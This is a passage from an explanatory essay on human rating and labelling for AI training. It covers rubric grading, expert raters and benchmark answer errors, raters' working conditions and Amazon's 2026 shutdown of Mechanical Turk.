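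A comparison covers only the two answers the rater saw, whereas a rubric can be used to grade thousands of new ones. For OpenAI's test *HealthBench* (2025), 262 doctors wrote rubrics with more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Reusing a rubric also repeats its writer's oversights. If a doctor forgets to penalise invented sources, no answer to that question loses points for them. The grader's mistakes also affect every answer, although a narrow question, such as whether the answer asks for a child's weight, leaves less room for bias than asking which answer is better.

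In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training on rubrics with training on a single overall score for each answer from an AI judge. Training on rubrics improved results on HealthBench by up to about 30%. The researchers worked mainly at Scale AI, which sells expert data. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which favours models trained on them.

### Do experts make better raters?

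Expertise clearly matters on specialised questions. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues had specialists write difficult four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in the same field chose the official answer 65% of the time. Skilled people from other fields chose it 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could use the web and spent an average of over half an hour on each question.

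Experts agree less on such material than their qualifications might suggest. A third of the specialists' answers differed from the official ones, and agreement rises only to an estimated 74% after excluding mistakes they later recognised. One expert per question may therefore not be enough, but a second expert costs far more than a second crowd worker.

The way a project selects expert work can also increase its error rate. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions published in 2025 by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. If 5% of submitted questions had a wrong official answer, and the models' answers differed from the official ones on 95% of those but only 15% of the rest, a quarter of the accepted questions would have wrong answers. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence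 contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology.

There is less evidence on whether expert data trains better models. The clearest case in this history is still shogi, where Bonanza played worse after retraining on amateurs' moves. But in Snow and colleagues' headline task, ordinary workers' labels were slightly more useful than an expert's. The difference fits the tasks, because judging a shogi position takes much more expertise than recognising a sad headline.

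*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied which chatbot comparisons are worth sending to people. Reward models trained on a chosen mixture of human and AI judgements did better than those trained on either alone. Human judgements helped most on requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. The study covers people in general rather than experts, but it suggests that paying for human judgement on every item is wasteful. A fair test of experts would give them and ordinary raters the same prompts and budget. The data companies' advertised selectivity is no substitute for such a test. Mercor, for example, says it accepts 1–2% of applicants, but that figure depends on how many people apply as well as on how good they are.

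### Working conditions and data quality

Raters with higher credentials still work under unstable conditions. A communications specialist told Bianet that a client suddenly cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. The grading criteria kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. The project then tripled its workforce, and her hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. Another contractor lost his work without warning when a two-year project ended.

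The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, and the results suggest that such problems are common. Of these workers, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those with a set time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of all respondents were paid for such time. Workers also complained of unpaid training. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, and the survey recorded workers' opinions of their accuracy rather than measuring it.

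Short time limits are the best-supported explanation for missed errors, though the evidence is indirect. Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* did not have to check a question's reasoning fully if that would take more than five minutes. This rule probably let through some of the errors that FutureHouse found, but nobody tested whether longer reviews would have caught them. Wen and colleagues' raters also approved many wrong answers under a time limit, although more time alone might not have helped.

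Some restrictions on workers have measurable drawbacks. When the researchers directly told Prolific workers not to use AI, the workers wrote summaries with fewer key terms, even among the summaries that the classifier marked as human. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave irrelevant or one-word answers. Another 14% had no keystroke data, which suggests they had switched off the tracking.

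Low pay is not clearly to blame for poor work. In experiments on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay made people do more work, but not better work. Pay could still affect who signs up and who stays, which their experiments did not test.

Unclear criteria and sudden dismissals plausibly affect ratings, but their effects are largely unmeasured. If a rubric changes halfway through a project, the older and newer scores measure different things. If experienced raters leave, their replacements have to learn the task again, and someone who fears losing access over one badly rated task has a reason to guess what the client wants. OpenAI trained and supported the raters in its summary project well and got consistent judgements, but it didn't compare these conditions with worse ones. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers often leave out how raters were trained and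 what they earned, so published research rarely allows that comparison either.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

By then researchers were using Mechanical Turk less. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' sample of 2,667 labelling tasks from language research, the share that used crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% in 2018–2021 to 25.0% in 2022–2025. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, said the platform had been declining for years and that Amazon seemed to be spending less on it while competitors grew, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*.

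Individual workers had also been losing access to their accounts. Computer Weekly reported that, from May 2024, Turkopticon identified hundreds of suspended accounts. One belonged to a 68-year-old man who could not buy food or pay his rent while he was locked out. 404 Media found that some suspended workers could not withdraw money they had already earned.

On July 30, 2026, Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* (2026) noted that AI companies now tended to use specialist suppliers with vetted experts. Amazon assured existing users in a banner on its site that the change would not affect them. Less than four weeks later, news broke that the whole platform would close on September 30.

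The only reason Amazon gave was that it regularly reviews its services and had decided to close this one "following an assessment". It did not mention AI-written answers, poor data or competition. Any of these may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Krystal Kauffman, a former full-time worker on the platform and a Turkopticon organiser, describes how workers learned of the closure. Only a fraction saw the notice on the site, and most of those she met heard the news from other workers in online groups. Amazon's email arrived on August 27, leaving them about a month to replace their income. She also lists older grievances, including faulty automatic suspensions, mass rejections of finished work and bans on people who shared an internet connection with another worker, such as a relative.

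Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) gave requesters until October 30 to approve or reject the remaining work, after which Amazon approved it automatically. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's service for labelling training data. Some insurance and travel companies still depended on the platform when Amazon announced the closure, and had five weeks to find workers elsewhere.
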